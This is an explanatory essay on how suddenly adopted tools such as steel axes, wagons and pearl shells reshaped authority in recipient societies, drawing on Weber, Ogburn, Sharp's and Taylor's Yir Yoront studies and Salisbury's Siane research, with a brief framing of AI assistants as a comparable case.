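# How Suddenly Adopted Tools Changed Authority in the Societies That Received Them, and What This Suggests About AI Assistants

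## What does it mean for a tool to change who holds authority?

Steel axes, snowmobiles, muskets and mobile phones have all reached communities that could not make them. Anthropologists and sociologists have studied what followed in many of these recipient societies (communities that adopt tools outsiders make and supply). They found expected effects, such as faster work and longer journeys. They also found that in some places people had stopped asking a husband for his axe, a rich man for a shell, or an old hunter for the way home. The people they used to ask often lost some say over other matters too. Elsewhere, the new tool gave an established leader more to decide.

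### Authority, force and wealth

Authority is the accepted right of a person or group to direct, advise or decide for others, and this acceptance separates it from force. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone will get his way despite resistance, for whatever reason, so even a robber has power. Authority also requires that people obey at least partly by choice, and normally that they believe the person giving the order is entitled to give it. Weber's smallest example is the head of a household, who gives orders without any staff to enforce them.

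Weber named three grounds for the belief. People may accept an order because legal rules empower the person who gives it, because custom has always given people in that position a say, or because they see exceptional gifts in the leader, which Weber called charisma. A charismatic leader who brings his followers no benefit for a long time is likely to lose them. A tool that makes a leader's services unnecessary would therefore probably hurt him sooner if he rose by personal success than if he holds his place by custom, though custom may not protect him either.

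Wealth is harder to distinguish from authority than force is. Weber's example is a large bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones. This is power through monopoly, and he would call it authority only if the large bank's managers could also give orders that the smaller banks obeyed simply because they were orders. He admitted that the line blurs, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery. A man who owns ten axes in a village where others borrow them is rich, but he has authority only if the borrowers also defer to him about a marriage or a quarrel.

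The definition of authority should cover advice as well as command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) separates practical authority, which gives people a reason to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them a reason to believe, as a doctor's diagnosis does. An axe mostly affects practical authority, while a satellite receiver that shows a hunter where he is affects theoretical authority. The entry also distinguishes authority that people accept from authority they ought to accept, and fieldwork can establish only the first.

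Acceptance of the same advice from the same person can vary widely within one village. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) retells a two-year campaign in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, where a health worker named Nelida tried to persuade housewives to boil their drinking water. Eleven adopted the practice. One of them, a migrant from the highlands whom the neighbours shunned, saw Nelida as a friendly authority and had little local approval to lose by listening to her. Other housewives saw Nelida as a "dirt inspector".

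### A house with one driver

Imagine a couple who live several miles from the nearest shop with their teenage son and the husband's elderly father. Only the wife can drive. To see a doctor or visit a friend, the others have to tell her where they want to go, pick a good moment to ask and fit the trip around her day, and she can refuse. Nobody put her in charge, but after a few years she more or less runs the family's week because every plan needs her agreement.

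So far this is only dependence. Now suppose a friend invites the old man to lunch and offers to drive him, and he still checks with his daughter-in-law before accepting. She now has authority, because he checks with her even when he doesn't need her car.

Owning a tool, lending it and knowing how to use it give people different kinds of power over others. If the old man owns the car and his wife drives it, each needs the other, because he can withhold the keys and she can refuse to drive. Lending the car preserves the lender's power, because the borrower must return it and ask again next time. Teaching someone to drive gives away the power that comes from the skill. Once the wife has taught her son, she can't take the skill back, although she may still control the car.

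Having a scarce skill doesn't by itself give someone the right to refuse. If the seventeen-year-old were the only driver, everyone would probably send him on errands, since a boy in that family can't decently say no to his grandfather. His elders would keep their authority even though he had the scarce skill. How much authority a tool gives its holder therefore depends on which requests the holder could already refuse, and from whom.

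Then a bus route opens. The wife drives as well as ever, and nobody has challenged her. Sociologists of exchange usually measure a person's dependence on someone by how much he wants what they provide and how easily he can get it elsewhere. The old man wants to see his doctor as much as before, but he now has another way to get there. He asks her for rides less often, and she hears less about his plans. The family now also depends on a bus company, which sets its timetable without consulting them.

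The wife in this example was a gatekeeper, a person others must go through to get a good, a skill or an answer. Many of the people who lost standing in the recorded cases were gatekeepers, and so were many who gained it.

### Kinship, trade and leadership

Authority in small communities rarely sits in a separate office, so researchers have looked for changes in it in three areas of ordinary life.

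A kinship role is the conduct a community expects of someone toward their relatives because of age, sex and descent, such as a younger brother deferring to an older one, or a woman borrowing from her husband before she tries anyone else. Relatives act out these roles each time one lends another a scarce tool. When the loans stop, they are still related, but they have lost a daily occasion for acting as senior and junior.

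In trade, authority depends partly on who can obtain what, and through whom. Where there are no shops, a man may rely on a trading partner, a person in another group with whom he has a lasting, personal exchange relationship. Such partners exchange both useful goods, such as axes, and prestige goods, which are scarce valuables, such as pearl shells, that people need for marriages, alliances or ceremonies. Controlling prestige goods gives a person standing. When supplies grow, an axe remains just as useful, but a shell no longer sets its owner apart once everyone has one.

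Leadership concerns who speaks and decides for the group. That may be a headman, a council or a man who has won followers, and some societies have no general leader. The absence of a leader is easy to miss because outsiders who arrive with goods tend to look for a chief to deal with, and may help make one man a chief by dealing with him.

### Where the question came from

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that material things usually change before the customs, laws and beliefs by which people live with them. He called these customs, laws and beliefs the "adaptive culture" and the delay "cultural lag", a term that became influential. His most fully worked example was industrial accidents. When people used hand tools, injuries were few, and an injured worker could reasonably be left to sue whoever had been careless. Powered machinery injured hundreds of thousands of Americans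 a year, yet the states went on relying on lawsuits well after Germany introduced a compensation scheme in 1884. One reason Ogburn gave for such delays comes close to the subject of authority. The people who need a new rule are often a different class from the people who can make it.

Taken to an extreme, Ogburn's idea of cultural lag becomes technological determinism, the view that a tool's properties largely fix its social effects. Ogburn did not go that far. He accepted that ideas sometimes change before things do, and that it can be hard to date when a lag begins and ends. According to the thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it lasted partly because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides. The charge of subjectivity is strong where authority is concerned, because calling a custom "lagging" requires first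 deciding which custom suits the new tool, and an elder and his junior may disagree about that.

Thirty years later, the question had become practical. Governments and aid agencies were sending out seeds, wells and wagons, and Cornell University was running seminars to train people to do this with fewer unexpected results. *Human Problems in Technological Change*, edited by Edward Spicer (1952), grew out of those seminars and presents fifteen cases. It starts from the principle that customs are connected, so a change in one will disturb others. In most of the cases, students read the background and had to predict the outcome before reading it. Spicer also supplied a checklist of eighteen questions, including who would immediately gain prestige from the change and who would lose social status.

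The opening case, by Wesley Bliss, describes how a wagon changed Choulik, a village of seven Papago (now Tohono O'odham) families in the Arizona desert. The headman obtained the wagon from the government's Indian agent around 1900. Women and children had gathered firewood by the armload, but with the wagon, men began to cut and haul it in bulk and to sell it in Tucson. Women made fewer pots because metal barrels carried by wagon replaced many of their water jars. Trading journeys for seed now took one or two men instead of several with packhorses, so fewer villagers met Mexican traders face to face. The village council had more to do because it treated the wagon as common property, assigned its use and organised the building of a road.

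Work shifted between men and women, fewer people handled trade, and the existing leaders became busier and probably stronger. Bliss suspected that this last result depended on chance. The headman's brothers had seen wagons while working for the railroad and persuaded him to apply for one. Bliss thought that if the first wagon had gone to a man of no rank, leadership might have shifted in disruptive ways. He conceded that he couldn't prove this, and nobody could from one village with no comparison. The conjecture is still useful because it attributes the effect on leadership mostly to who received the wagon and very little to the wagon itself.

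The casebook also included Lauriston Sharp's chapter on steel axes among the Yir Yoront of northern Australia, a story that Rogers brought to a wide audience. His textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations*, was first published in 1962 and reached its fifth edition in 2003. *What are the most-cited publications in the social sciences* (Green, 2016) ranked it second among social-science books by citations on Google Scholar, behind Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In the 1983 edition, Rogers used the axes to teach "change agents", the professionals who promote new practices, that they can foresee a tool's form and function more easily than its meaning to the people who receive it. The missionaries who gave out the axes knew that an axe cuts, but they missed what borrowing one had meant to the Yir Yoront.

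Rogers's second lesson, about inequality, shows how wealth can turn into authority. He drew on a study of 56 Colombian coffee growers between 1963 and 1970. The seventeen who planted new varieties raised their average net income from 6,700 to 21,000 pesos, while the other thirty-nine went from 4,500 to 12,000. Some adopters also bought land from non-adopters, and eleven of the non-adopters gave up farming and either moved away or became day labourers working under a boss.

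### What the evidence is made of

Most knowledge of these changes comes from fieldwork, in which a researcher lives with a community for months or years and records who borrows, trades, speaks and gives way. Only fieldwork lets researchers watch people exercise authority, but they seldom arrive before the tool does, so they have to reconstruct what came before it. Sharp worked among people who still remembered and used stone axes, yet he thought steel axes had probably reached them through Aboriginal trade long before they had regular contact with whites.

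Researchers rely on older people's accounts of the earlier period. Elders know things that no document records, such as how people were expected to ask for a loan, but their own gains and losses may affect what they remember. A man who has lost standing may recall that the young always obeyed, while a woman who has gained some freedom may remember the same years as harsher than they were. Both describe the rule more readily than the exceptions. A researcher who compares that remembered rule with how people actually behave now will almost automatically conclude that authority has declined.

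Mission and trade records provide a partial check on memory. A storekeeper's ledger can show when goods arrived, how many, and at what price, which people tend to remember poorly. But it won't show who had to ask whom for the goods afterwards, and missionaries wrote for their own purposes.

Some writers have used prehistory to fill in what a society was like before a new tool arrived. *The Revolution of the Ax* (1959) treated peoples who had recently received steel as a chance to observe the shift from stone to metal in the present day, on the assumption that "our neolithic contemporaries" must have reacted much as the first farmers of Europe did. This assumption makes their societies before steel seem ancient and unchanging, when these peoples had their own histories of trade, quarrels and earlier novelties.

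New tools often arrived in the same years as missions, wages, disease, police and schools, so their effects are hard to separate. Sharp wrote that he could not isolate all the results of the axe. Bliss ended his account when Choulik acquired more than one wagon, because so many other novelties then followed that he could no longer trace the wagon's effects.

Restudies are most useful for checking predictions. A second researcher who returns to the same people or records can see whether a predicted collapse happened. But many things will have changed the community since the first visit, and the second researcher may ask different questions. When the two accounts disagree, the society may have changed or the first observer may have been wrong, and telling which can take a lot of work.

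AI assistants are systems built on large language models that answer questions and carry out tasks on request. They now offer help that people used to seek from a parent, a colleague or a professional. A few companies, far from most of their users, make these assistants, which have spread so recently that researchers can still directly observe some of life before them.

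## What did steel axes do to the Yir Yoront, and did the predicted collapse come?

The Yir Yoront lived by hunting, fishing and gathering on the western side of Cape York Peninsula, in far north Queensland. Lauriston Sharp, an American anthropologist, spent 29 months with them and their neighbours on an Aboriginal reserve between 1933 and 1935. In *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (1952), he argued that steel axes from an Anglican mission had deprived the older men of much of their authority, and he predicted that the whole culture would collapse. In 1968 another anthropologist, John Taylor, went to the same reserve to find out whether it had.

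### Asking for a stone axe

The stone for the axes (strictly, hatchets) came from quarries some 650 kilometres to the south. Taylor's doctoral thesis, *Of acts and axes* (1984), summarises how the stone travelled. Men exchanged bamboo spears barbed with stingray spines for roughly shaped pieces of stone. Both passed along a network of trading partners and gained value the farther they moved from their source. Partners met at large dry-season ceremonies held to initiate boys into manhood, where a man might try to get a year's supply of axe heads. Partners were also ranked. A man might count his partner in the next group as a younger brother, which gave him a slight advantage in their dealings.

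The older men made and owned the axes because they had the trading partners. Women, children and young men needed axes too, but had to borrow them from older male relatives, and kinship determined whom they could ask. They had to ask again for each job, so they often acted out these kinship roles.

The stone axe was also a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. The Yir Yoront's totemic clans were descent groups tied by myth to certain places, species and things. Many members of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan took their personal names from the axe's mythical associations, and only the clan's men could act out the mythical episodes in which the axe appeared. For everyone else, the axe, like the spear, the spear-thrower and the firestick, stood for masculinity.

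### Steel from the mission

A few steel axes arrived with Aboriginal people who worked on cattle stations to the south, but the main supplier was the Mitchell River mission. People could buy an axe at the mission store, earn one by working, or get one as a present at a festival. The missionaries also gave axes to people they thought deserving. Sharp pointed out that the missionaries and the bush people had different ideas of who the "better" men were, so a man could hardly know how to earn an axe from the mission, whereas he had known what to expect from a trading partner.

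Older men often got no steel axes. Some stayed away from the mission because they had learned from earlier dealings with whites to expect harsh treatment. The missionaries were also more interested in the young. According to Taylor, the Anglicans who planned the mission at the start of the twentieth century thought they could do little with older people beyond winning their confidence, and decided to concentrate on young men and women.

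Steel axes therefore went to women, young men and boys, none of whom had owned a stone one. A woman called a steel axe "my" axe, which she never did with a stone axe. An old man might still have only a stone axe while his wife and sons had steel ones, and he had to ask them to borrow one. Sharp called the result a "revolutionary confusion of sex, age, and kinship roles". He thought wives and sons welcomed their new freedom but that it left them, like the old men, confused and insecure.

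The axe's efficiency explains little of this. By Sharp's account, people used steel for hardly more than they had used stone, their standard of living did not rise, and they spent any time they saved on sleep. But the arrival of steel did change how people got axes, how many there were, and who owned them. If the missionaries had given steel axes only to senior men, those men could have gone on lending them much as before.

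It is hard to tell how common the reversal was, because Sharp's analysis includes no count of the women who owned steel axes or the husbands who borrowed them. Parts of it also describe what an old man might do, without naming a man who did it. The detail about "my" axe is better evidence because it records how women actually spoke.

Trading partnerships also weakened. A "younger brother" who lived close to the mission could get steel more easily than his senior partner in the bush, so he had less reason to defer. He might give the axe to a lover instead of bringing it to his partner. Some men prostituted their wives to near strangers in return for steel axes and other goods. With less to trade, people had less reason to go to the big ceremonies, and those who went enjoyed them less.

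### One person in charge

Sharp thought that getting axes from whites had also taught the Yir Yoront a relationship in which one person gives orders to several at once, which they had scarcely known outside the immediate family. Kinship placed each person above some relatives and below others, so in any ordinary group a man could direct a few of those present and had to defer to others. They had no chief, but they could still burn off grassland, drive game or stage a ceremony because everyone knew what to do.

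At a mission Christmas party, one or two white people told the whole crowd what to do, ignoring differences of age, sex and kinship that mattered a great deal to its members. White employers tried to organise work in the same way, through an Aboriginal "boss". Sharp wrote that when they put one man in charge of a gang digging post holes, the half who ranked below him worked and the half who ranked above him went to sleep.

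Taylor later corrected part of this picture. Some people did have authority before the missions came. Stewards looked after tracts of land, certain relatives arranged betrothals, and each clan had ritual leaders. Most people could expect to hold some such position during their lives, but each position covered only a limited matter or a small number of people. The white boss was new in having control over everyone in all matters.

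Old men resisted being ignored. While Sharp was staying at the mission one wet season, his toothpaste began to disappear quickly because old men were taking it to use in harmful magic against the mission staff and some of the younger Aboriginal men. Sharp read this as an attempt to recover lost power, and he noted that it had little effect, perhaps because people at the mission no longer had much confidence in any magic.

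### Why Sharp expected a collapse

Sharp thought steel axes did their worst damage to belief. The Yir Yoront assumed that the present copied a mythical past in which ancestors had fixed the order of the world. Sharp used canoes to show how firmly they held this belief. The Yir Yoront crossed rivers and tidal inlets, some full of crocodiles and sharks, by clinging to a light log. They knew that people forty-five miles north had bark canoes and that the bark grew in their own country too, but they had no canoes because their ancestors had not had them. To adopt canoes, they would have needed a myth that gave the canoe to one of their ancestors.

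They had taken up the steel axe without any such myth, and they could not agree which clan it belonged to. As an axe, it seemed to belong with the stone axe to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. But white people and their belongings were totems of the Corpse clan, as were ghosts, which people thought of as white. Sharp believed that people had begun to suspect the old myths were wrong because they took so little account of the white man's world, and in his most quoted phrase he wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system".

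Sharp had already set out the theory behind this in his 1937 doctoral thesis, which Taylor quotes at length. He argued that myth bound the land, the social groups and the totems so tightly that none could change without the others. People could absorb a few novelties, but the system was "dangerously brittle", and several hard jolts would bring it down. In 1952 he described a "mental and moral void" that foreshadowed the destruction of the culture and perhaps the extinction of the people. He expected those still in the bush to grow more anxious as the myths failed. They might then turn to symbolic aggression, apathy or "some more realistic approach", and a perceptive missionary could help them build a new set of beliefs.

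The prediction had no date, and it left several outcomes open. Its firm part was that totemic belief would go.

Sharp had some evidence for the predicted collapse. He had found that the bush and mission populations were falling at the same rate, and he attributed the decline to the pressure of white culture, not to introduced diseases. He had also seen Aboriginal people farther south, on cattle stations and at the edges of frontier towns, who in his view had lost their totemic system and sunk into apathy. He thought they were at a later stage of the same process.

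That comparison was weak because settlers had been taking land around the lower Mitchell River for cattle since the 1880s, while the people Sharp lived with still held their country. Sharp had no comparison group that had kept its land and still become demoralized, so he could not tell whether the southern people were suffering because their myths had failed or because they were losing the places where they lived.

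### What Taylor found at Edward River

People living in the bush kept asking for a mission of their own after an earlier outpost closed. In 1938, three years after Sharp left, the missionary J. W. Chapman founded one at Edward River with the consent of the land's stewards. By 1942, nearly all the people who had remained in the bush had settled in mission villages. Chapman ran Edward River alone for most of the time until 1950. People still had to hunt and fish because the gardens and supplies could not feed them all year.

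In church records, the settlement later looked much as Sharp had said it might. By 1967 the clergy had baptised about 270 people, in a village of about 280, and 25 of the 53 recognised couples had married in church. Someone relying only on the parish register would have concluded that Christianity had replaced the old beliefs.

Taylor had read Sharp's article as an undergraduate and wanted to know what had happened next. When he began fieldwork in 1968, the state government had just taken over from the church and attendance at services had dropped steeply. In *Goods and Gods*, a later essay about the follow-up, Taylor reports that adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation. He mapped totemic sites and could match them with Sharp's maps. In the bush, people behaved as though spirits and powers filled the country around them, and they carefully introduced newcomers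 to each tract. He also reports that men still owned the axes and women still had to borrow them.

Taylor gives the axes only one sentence and does not say how the older pattern had come back, or whether it had ever gone away. Perhaps the women with their own axes had mostly lived at the Mitchell River mission, or perhaps husbands took control again once every household could get steel. The change that Sharp had called revolutionary did not last at Edward River, if it happened there at all.

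Taylor did not follow exactly the same people as Sharp. Most of the Yir Yoront who were still in the bush moved to Kowanyama, 65 kilometres to the south. Only a few went to Edward River, where most residents were Kuuk Thaayorre or spoke one of the Wik dialects. Taylor thought the test was fair because Sharp had also worked with the Kuuk Thaayorre and had used "Yir Yoront" in 1952 as a convenient label for several groups. But the test does not show how the Yir Yoront fared at Kowanyama, which had a larger and much older mission.

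### New myths and new funerals

Edward River people had fitted white people into their myths. In one story, two brothers, angry that others had held an initiation without them, set fire to a great grass hut while everyone slept. In the version Taylor heard, the people who jumped out first and escaped the flames became whites, those with slight burns became Chinese people and people of mixed descent, and those with worse burns became other Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders. Taylor thought someone had added those few sentences to an older story, which makes sense without them.

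Another myth explained why white people had books and guns. In it, God tried to teach the Old People to read and write, but they found it too hard and gave back the pencils, books and guns. God told them to keep their spears and live on bush food. Many people also identified God with Poonchr, a creator in their own myths who lived in the sky and came down by a magical rope.

Funerals changed more than anything else. Before the settlement, people exposed the body on forked poles, kept away from the place of death, and later buried or cremated the remains in public. The missionaries insisted on immediate burial, and nobody could abandon a whole village because one resident had died. At first, families left the dead person's hut empty, which was easy when huts were made of palm thatch. In 1964 a cyclone destroyed the village, and the government began to build permanent three-bedroom houses.

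The community responded with the "house opening". Dancers led a procession around the house and went in, and then relatives and neighbours rushed inside to weep, stamp and bang on the walls. After a feast, performers danced scenes from the myths, many of them taken from the old initiation ceremonies. Some of the dances came from the Torres Strait Islanders. After the dancing, another family could move in. The community also created a ceremony for sharing out a dead person's belongings among close relatives, because people now owned things worth inheriting.

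Other rituals stopped. People no longer performed the rites meant to increase food species, since most of their food came from the store. They held the last initiation in 1946. Initiations had made boys into men and advanced senior men in ritual standing, so older men probably lost a good deal when initiations ended, even though everyone still believed the myths. By Taylor's time, some younger men had never learned the old dances and performed the Islander ones at house openings instead.

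### Where Sharp went wrong

Taylor traced the error to a list in Sharp's 1937 thesis, which recorded more than 220 totems for a single clan, Freshwater/Rain, with about forty members. They included 74 natural species, 30 man-made objects and other things to do with daily life, and 91 parts, states and activities of the human body and mind, among them sores, shame and marriage. Only 17 of the clan's totems also belonged to other clans. Taylor calculated that if the other 25 clans had lists of similar length with as little overlap, the people had some 5,000 totems in all, practically a catalogue of everything in the world. In such a system, a new thing that belonged to no clan would be a serious problem.

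Thirty-five years later, Taylor could not collect a list nearly as long. One of his maps shows 65 totemic sites for seven clans, and he thought it was complete or nearly complete for two of them. He came to think that a totem was mainly a label for a mythical event at a particular place, and that a clan showed it owned the land by owning the story. On this view, a clan did not need a myth about axes or aeroplanes, because neither gave anyone a claim to land.

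People also assumed that whites had stories of their own. When Taylor asked one man which site belonged to the introduced wild pig, the man said there was none on the reserve, but there must be one somewhere and a white man probably had it. When alcohol caused trouble, people scolded each other, saying they did not have the story for it and did not yet know how to use it.

Sharp's own canoe example also suggests this. He had written that the Yir Yoront assumed canoes belonged to the ancestral world of the northern tribes. They already accepted that other peoples could have true accounts of things missing from their own stories. Sharp had used the example to show how hard it was for them to adopt anything new, but the same assumption let them use an axe and leave the missionaries to explain where it came from.

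Taylor's finding that people still held totemic beliefs is much firmer than his explanation of why Sharp expected them to lose those beliefs. He never collected totems from living members of the Freshwater/Rain clan, and he admitted that he could not tell whether the clan had been unusual in Sharp's day or whether people had since forgotten many totems. Sharp also wrote in 1937 that some states and actions, such as happiness and hunting, were not totems, so his scheme was a little looser than Taylor's arithmetic suggests.

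Taylor also reinterpreted the anxiety Sharp had seen in the 1930s. He thought much of the odd behaviour arose because people wanted European goods and could not rely on getting them. They solved the problem by inviting a mission. They may also have wanted protection, since Taylor mentions reports that stockmen sometimes kidnapped children from the reserve to work on cattle stations. In Taylor's view, people understood they would have to change in return for the goods, but they left it to the whites to decide how.

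### Who ran the settlement

The government had also predicted that if Edward River had the houses, jobs and offices of a country town, its people would learn to run it like one. Taylor compared this prediction with what he saw between 1968 and 1975 and concluded that it was failing too.

Work gangs were supposed to have a white overseer, an Aboriginal foreman and "leading hands" who passed orders down. In practice, men obeyed an Aboriginal foreman only if kinship entitled him to direct them. Foremen repeated the overseer's instructions but would not make decisions themselves, and they usually resigned if an overseer scolded them for it. Gangs worked best when the overseer gave each man his orders personally. More than thirty years after Sharp's fieldwork, people still would not take orders from a relative who had no right to give them.

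The elected council had the same difficulty. By law, councillors were responsible for order and discipline, but residents wanted them to carry requests to the manager and explain local matters to him. In late 1969 the settlement had far too many dogs, many of them sick, and a visiting medical team showed councillors the parasites in a dog's blood under a microscope. The manager wanted the council to make owners keep fewer dogs. The councillors asked around and reported that nobody could agree on a limit.

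The manager then decided that owners should pay two dollars to register each healthy dog. Registered dogs would get a collar, and the police would shoot any dog without one. Stockmen took leather from the saddlery store and made false collars for relatives who could not afford the fee. On the day of the shooting, women hid unregistered dogs under their skirts, and the Aboriginal police fired two shots in several hours. The manager never raised the subject again. The councillors had avoided both giving orders to their neighbours and openly refusing the manager.

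Owning expensive new goods did not make people bosses. A few people saved enough to buy boats, outboard motors or good rifles, and relatives immediately asked to use them. Owners who lent freely kept their good name but usually ended up with a broken motor, while those who refused were called mean and "too much like migloo", meaning white people. Like the teenage driver whose grandfather expects a lift, these owners had something that others needed but no accepted right to refuse. By contrast, custom already gave the old men who owned stone axes authority over the juniors and wives who borrowed them.

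White staff could refuse because they were not related to anyone there. Taylor cites the anthropologist Fred Myers, who observed something similar among the Pintupi, another Aboriginal people. A Pintupi councillor who wanted to keep others from using a vehicle would ask the white boss to hold the keys. Leaving such decisions to outsiders kept relatives on roughly equal terms and gave them someone else to blame. Taylor concludes that Edward River people had protected their own ideas about authority by creating a permanent place for outside managers.

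The managers' authority rested partly on residents' consent. Residents thought it right that staff should direct the work, and in return expected each of them to be a "good helper for the people". When a staff member persistently fell short, residents found ways to get rid of him. But the law also gave the managers power that did not depend on consent. In 1975 the federal government objected that Queensland officials could still direct reserve residents to work, and that the state's rules discriminated against residents over pay, property and expulsion. Taylor's account focuses on what residents preferred, but it is difficult to know how much they would have left to outsiders if they had been free to choose.

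The axe had little to do with this loss of self-government. Before 1938 there was no village to govern, and relatives could settle most matters among themselves. At Edward River, someone had to allocate wages, houses and water to several hundred people, many of whom were not close kin. The mission and then the government took on that work, after first gaining their position by supplying things people wanted. Sharp had seen the start of this when he wrote that a man who wanted steel gave up self-reliance for dependence on an unpredictable missionary. He was right about the dependence, but he expected the lasting harm to come from the loss of belief.

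In 1984 Queensland passed a law that would give control of the reserves to elected Aboriginal councils within about three years. Taylor expected the law to fail at Edward River because it again required people to accept orders from neighbours who had no kinship claim on them. He warned that applying the law insensitively might do the kind of damage Sharp had predicted from the steel axe.

When Taylor returned in 1988, he found rape, theft, widespread alcohol abuse, neglect of children and old people, and fighting that fairly often ended in killings. Some of this resembles the breakdown Sharp had feared. But Sharp had expected people to lose their myths first and then fall into disorder, whereas in 1988 they still held their ceremonies and knew their stories. Taylor's essay doesn't discuss what caused the violence, so we can't attribute it to the axes, the managers or the new law. He thought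 tradition had no remedy for it. A lay preacher, one of the few regular churchgoers, hoped the church would train people to lead. Taylor wrote that he lacked Sharp's courage to predict whether it could.

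## What happened to leaders in highland New Guinea when steel and shells arrived in bulk?

In the highlands of New Guinea, steel axes mostly passed through existing leaders, who grew stronger for a time. Shells had a more mixed effect. Highland leaders owed much of their standing to giving away shells that other men could rarely get, but Europeans flew shells in to pay for food and labour.

Anthropologists call such a leader a big-man. He inherits no office, earns his position through exchange, oratory and followers, and can lose it. Andrew Strathern, who studied the Mount Hagen area, wrote in *The Rope of Moka* (1971) that only a few men there stayed at the top for several years, while others won less prestige and might soon lose it. So one big-man losing his position is no evidence that a new import has weakened big-men in general.

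### Steel ahead of the government

The Siane, some 13,000 to 15,000 gardeners and pig-keepers west of Goroka, used only stone tools when Australian prospectors first walked through their country in 1933. Within twenty years they had switched entirely to steel. Government patrols did not enter most of the area until 1945, so for twelve years the new goods travelled along the Siane's own exchange routes. The effects of steel are therefore easier to separate from those of missions and police here than in most places.

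The anthropologist Richard Salisbury lived with the Siane in 1952 and 1953. He developed his doctoral thesis, *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea* (1957, signed Salisbury-Rowswell), into a book, *From Stone to Steel* (1962). He estimated that men had spent about 80 per cent of their time on subsistence (gardening, building and making things) when they used stone tools, and 50 per cent once they had steel.

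The figure for steel comes from observation. Salisbury chose twelve of a village's ninety-one men and youths and, without telling them, tracked three at a time, changing the three each week. Including a trial week, this gave him 213½ days of recorded activity. The sample was small, and it included both village officials, who accounted for five of the eight and a half days that the twelve spent on court cases.

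Salisbury relied on what people told him to estimate how long the work had taken with stone axes. After a day of watching garden work, his most reliable informant said it would have taken three times as long with stone. Others said three or four times. Salisbury used three and applied it only to tasks that needed an axe. For example, 46 days' work on the clan's large gardens with steel included 36½ days of clearing and fencing and 9½ of planting. Tripling the clearing and fencing to 109½ days and adding the planting gives 119 days with stone, about two and a half times as long.

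The answer depends heavily on that multiplier. If it was four, subsistence would have taken more time than a man had, so either four is too high or people used to grow less food. If it was two, garden work and building would have taken about 60 per cent of men's time instead of about 80, and steel would have saved them only about half as much time on those tasks. Salisbury thought three was conservative. His one independent check was everyone's agreement that in the old days men had to start a new garden as soon as they finished the last.

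The true ratio probably also varied from place to place. *Known and Unknown Stone* (Sillitoe, 2024) reports that 115 work axes from the Wola, who lived far from the quarries, had blades averaging only nine centimetres long. It also cites a comparison in which people near the quarries had blades five or six inches long, while the distant Wiru had blades of two or three inches. Men used large and small blades for the same jobs, but large ones felled trees better, so those with the smallest axes may have gained most from steel.

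### Where the time went

The Siane already had enough food and used the time to expand the area under cultivation only slightly. By Salisbury's estimate, the share of men's time spent on ceremonies and settling disputes rose from about 5 per cent to 18 per cent. Another 17 per cent went on activities that Europeans had introduced: government work, mission services and football.

The increase in ceremonial time is less certain than it looks. Salisbury had no record of how long men spent on ceremonies before steel, so he assumed that ceremonies and crafts took up whatever time other activities left over. If stone axes were faster than he thought, men had more time for ceremonies before steel than he estimated. But his informants also described an increase. They said that before Europeans came, only the couple's close kin and one or two big-men attended a wedding. By the 1950s, whole villages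 attended.

Men also fought more. Salisbury counted three large wars in one valley between 1938 and 1945, in which people burned villages and drove clans out. For the previous twenty-five years he had heard of only four burnings, each in a war between two clans. He warned that the count was incomplete, and recent wars are easier to remember than old ones. Still, an increase is plausible, because steel tools shortened the work of clearing gardens and left men more time for long wars.

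Women's work hardly changed. They weeded, carried crops and firewood, cooked, made net bags and tended pigs, and steel axes helped with none of this. Salisbury estimated that subsistence work took 80 per cent of their time both before and after steel. But he admitted that he had checked women's time less thoroughly than men's, and he inferred the earlier figure from the later one, reasoning that their tools and gardens were much the same. Their work may well have increased, since bigger ceremonies required more pork, and people told him they were building more pig houses outside the villages.

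Salisbury also thought that before steel, a man had little time to play the "aggressive, theatrical orator" whom anthropologists met in the highlands. If he was right, the public speechmaking by which big-men won followers had grown considerably within one generation, and visitors could easily have mistaken it for ancient custom.

### Why the big-men gained

When the first white men appeared, the Siane took them for spirits returning from the land of the dead. Only a few warriors and big-men dared to go near, and they received shells, knives and axes on their villages' behalf. More goods came through exchange with groups closer to the airstrips, and big-men were the most active in exchange.

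A big-man needed only one axe for his own work. He gave the rest away at ceremonies or kept them, and poorer men in his clan could borrow those he kept when he wasn't using them. Soon practically every man had steel. This did big-men little harm because their standing depended on what they gave to other clans. Steel had harmed the old men of the Yir Yoront more, because juniors no longer had to ask them for an axe. As far as Salisbury's account shows, women did not get the axes. Sillitoe found that Wola men had never let women handle stone axes and applied the same taboo to steel ones.

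Salisbury thought rising prices also strengthened the big-men. A Siane bride-price had once been two or three broken pieces of pearl shell and a few other valuables. A young man's relatives helped him pay it, and he could soon repay them from the pigs his wife raised. As shells spread outward from the European settlements, people demanded larger payments, and the few valuables a young couple could produce were no longer worth much. Big-men received the large payments and could make them in turn. Villages far from the Europeans also lost wives to richer villages nearer the source of shells, which was still causing unrest in 1953.

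When young men began to earn wages on the coast, their elders took a large share of the earnings. Salisbury recorded that one nineteen-year-old who came home after eighteen months gave away 133 shillings' worth of the goods he brought back and kept 110 shillings' worth. Nearly four-fifths of what he gave went to village officials, lineage heads and big-men, or their families. The head of his own lineage received the most and killed a pig for him in return.

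Big-men could gain only so much in this way. In *From Stone to Steel*, Salisbury argued that people will obey a powerful man only up to a point, after which they feel slighted and demand their rights. He also distinguished authority, which belongs to a recognised position such as father, from the looser influence that a man acquires by giving valuables. A big-man had mostly influence, and he lost it if his neighbours stopped deferring to him.

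### Shells by the planeload

Around Mount Hagen, farther west, the most admired valuable was the pearl shell, which people cut into a crescent and often mounted on a board of resin. These shells had been rare, according to Barron (1989) in *Traditional Currencies of Papua New Guinea*. They changed hands many times on the way up from the coast, and the people of Hagen, who dealt only with their immediate neighbours, did not know where they came from. Owners carefully patched broken shells, and a man expecting a shell might lie awake for several nights before it came.

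Men used the shells in moka, a system of competitive gifts between clans that were often allies. A man might give a partner two pearl shells and a pig, and later receive eight or ten shells. He recorded his success on a pendant of bamboo strips, one for each set of eight shells. A man with many partners had many shells passing through his hands, which gave him control over who got them. Anyone who needed shells for a marriage, or to compensate another clan for a death, would have found it hard to manage without him.

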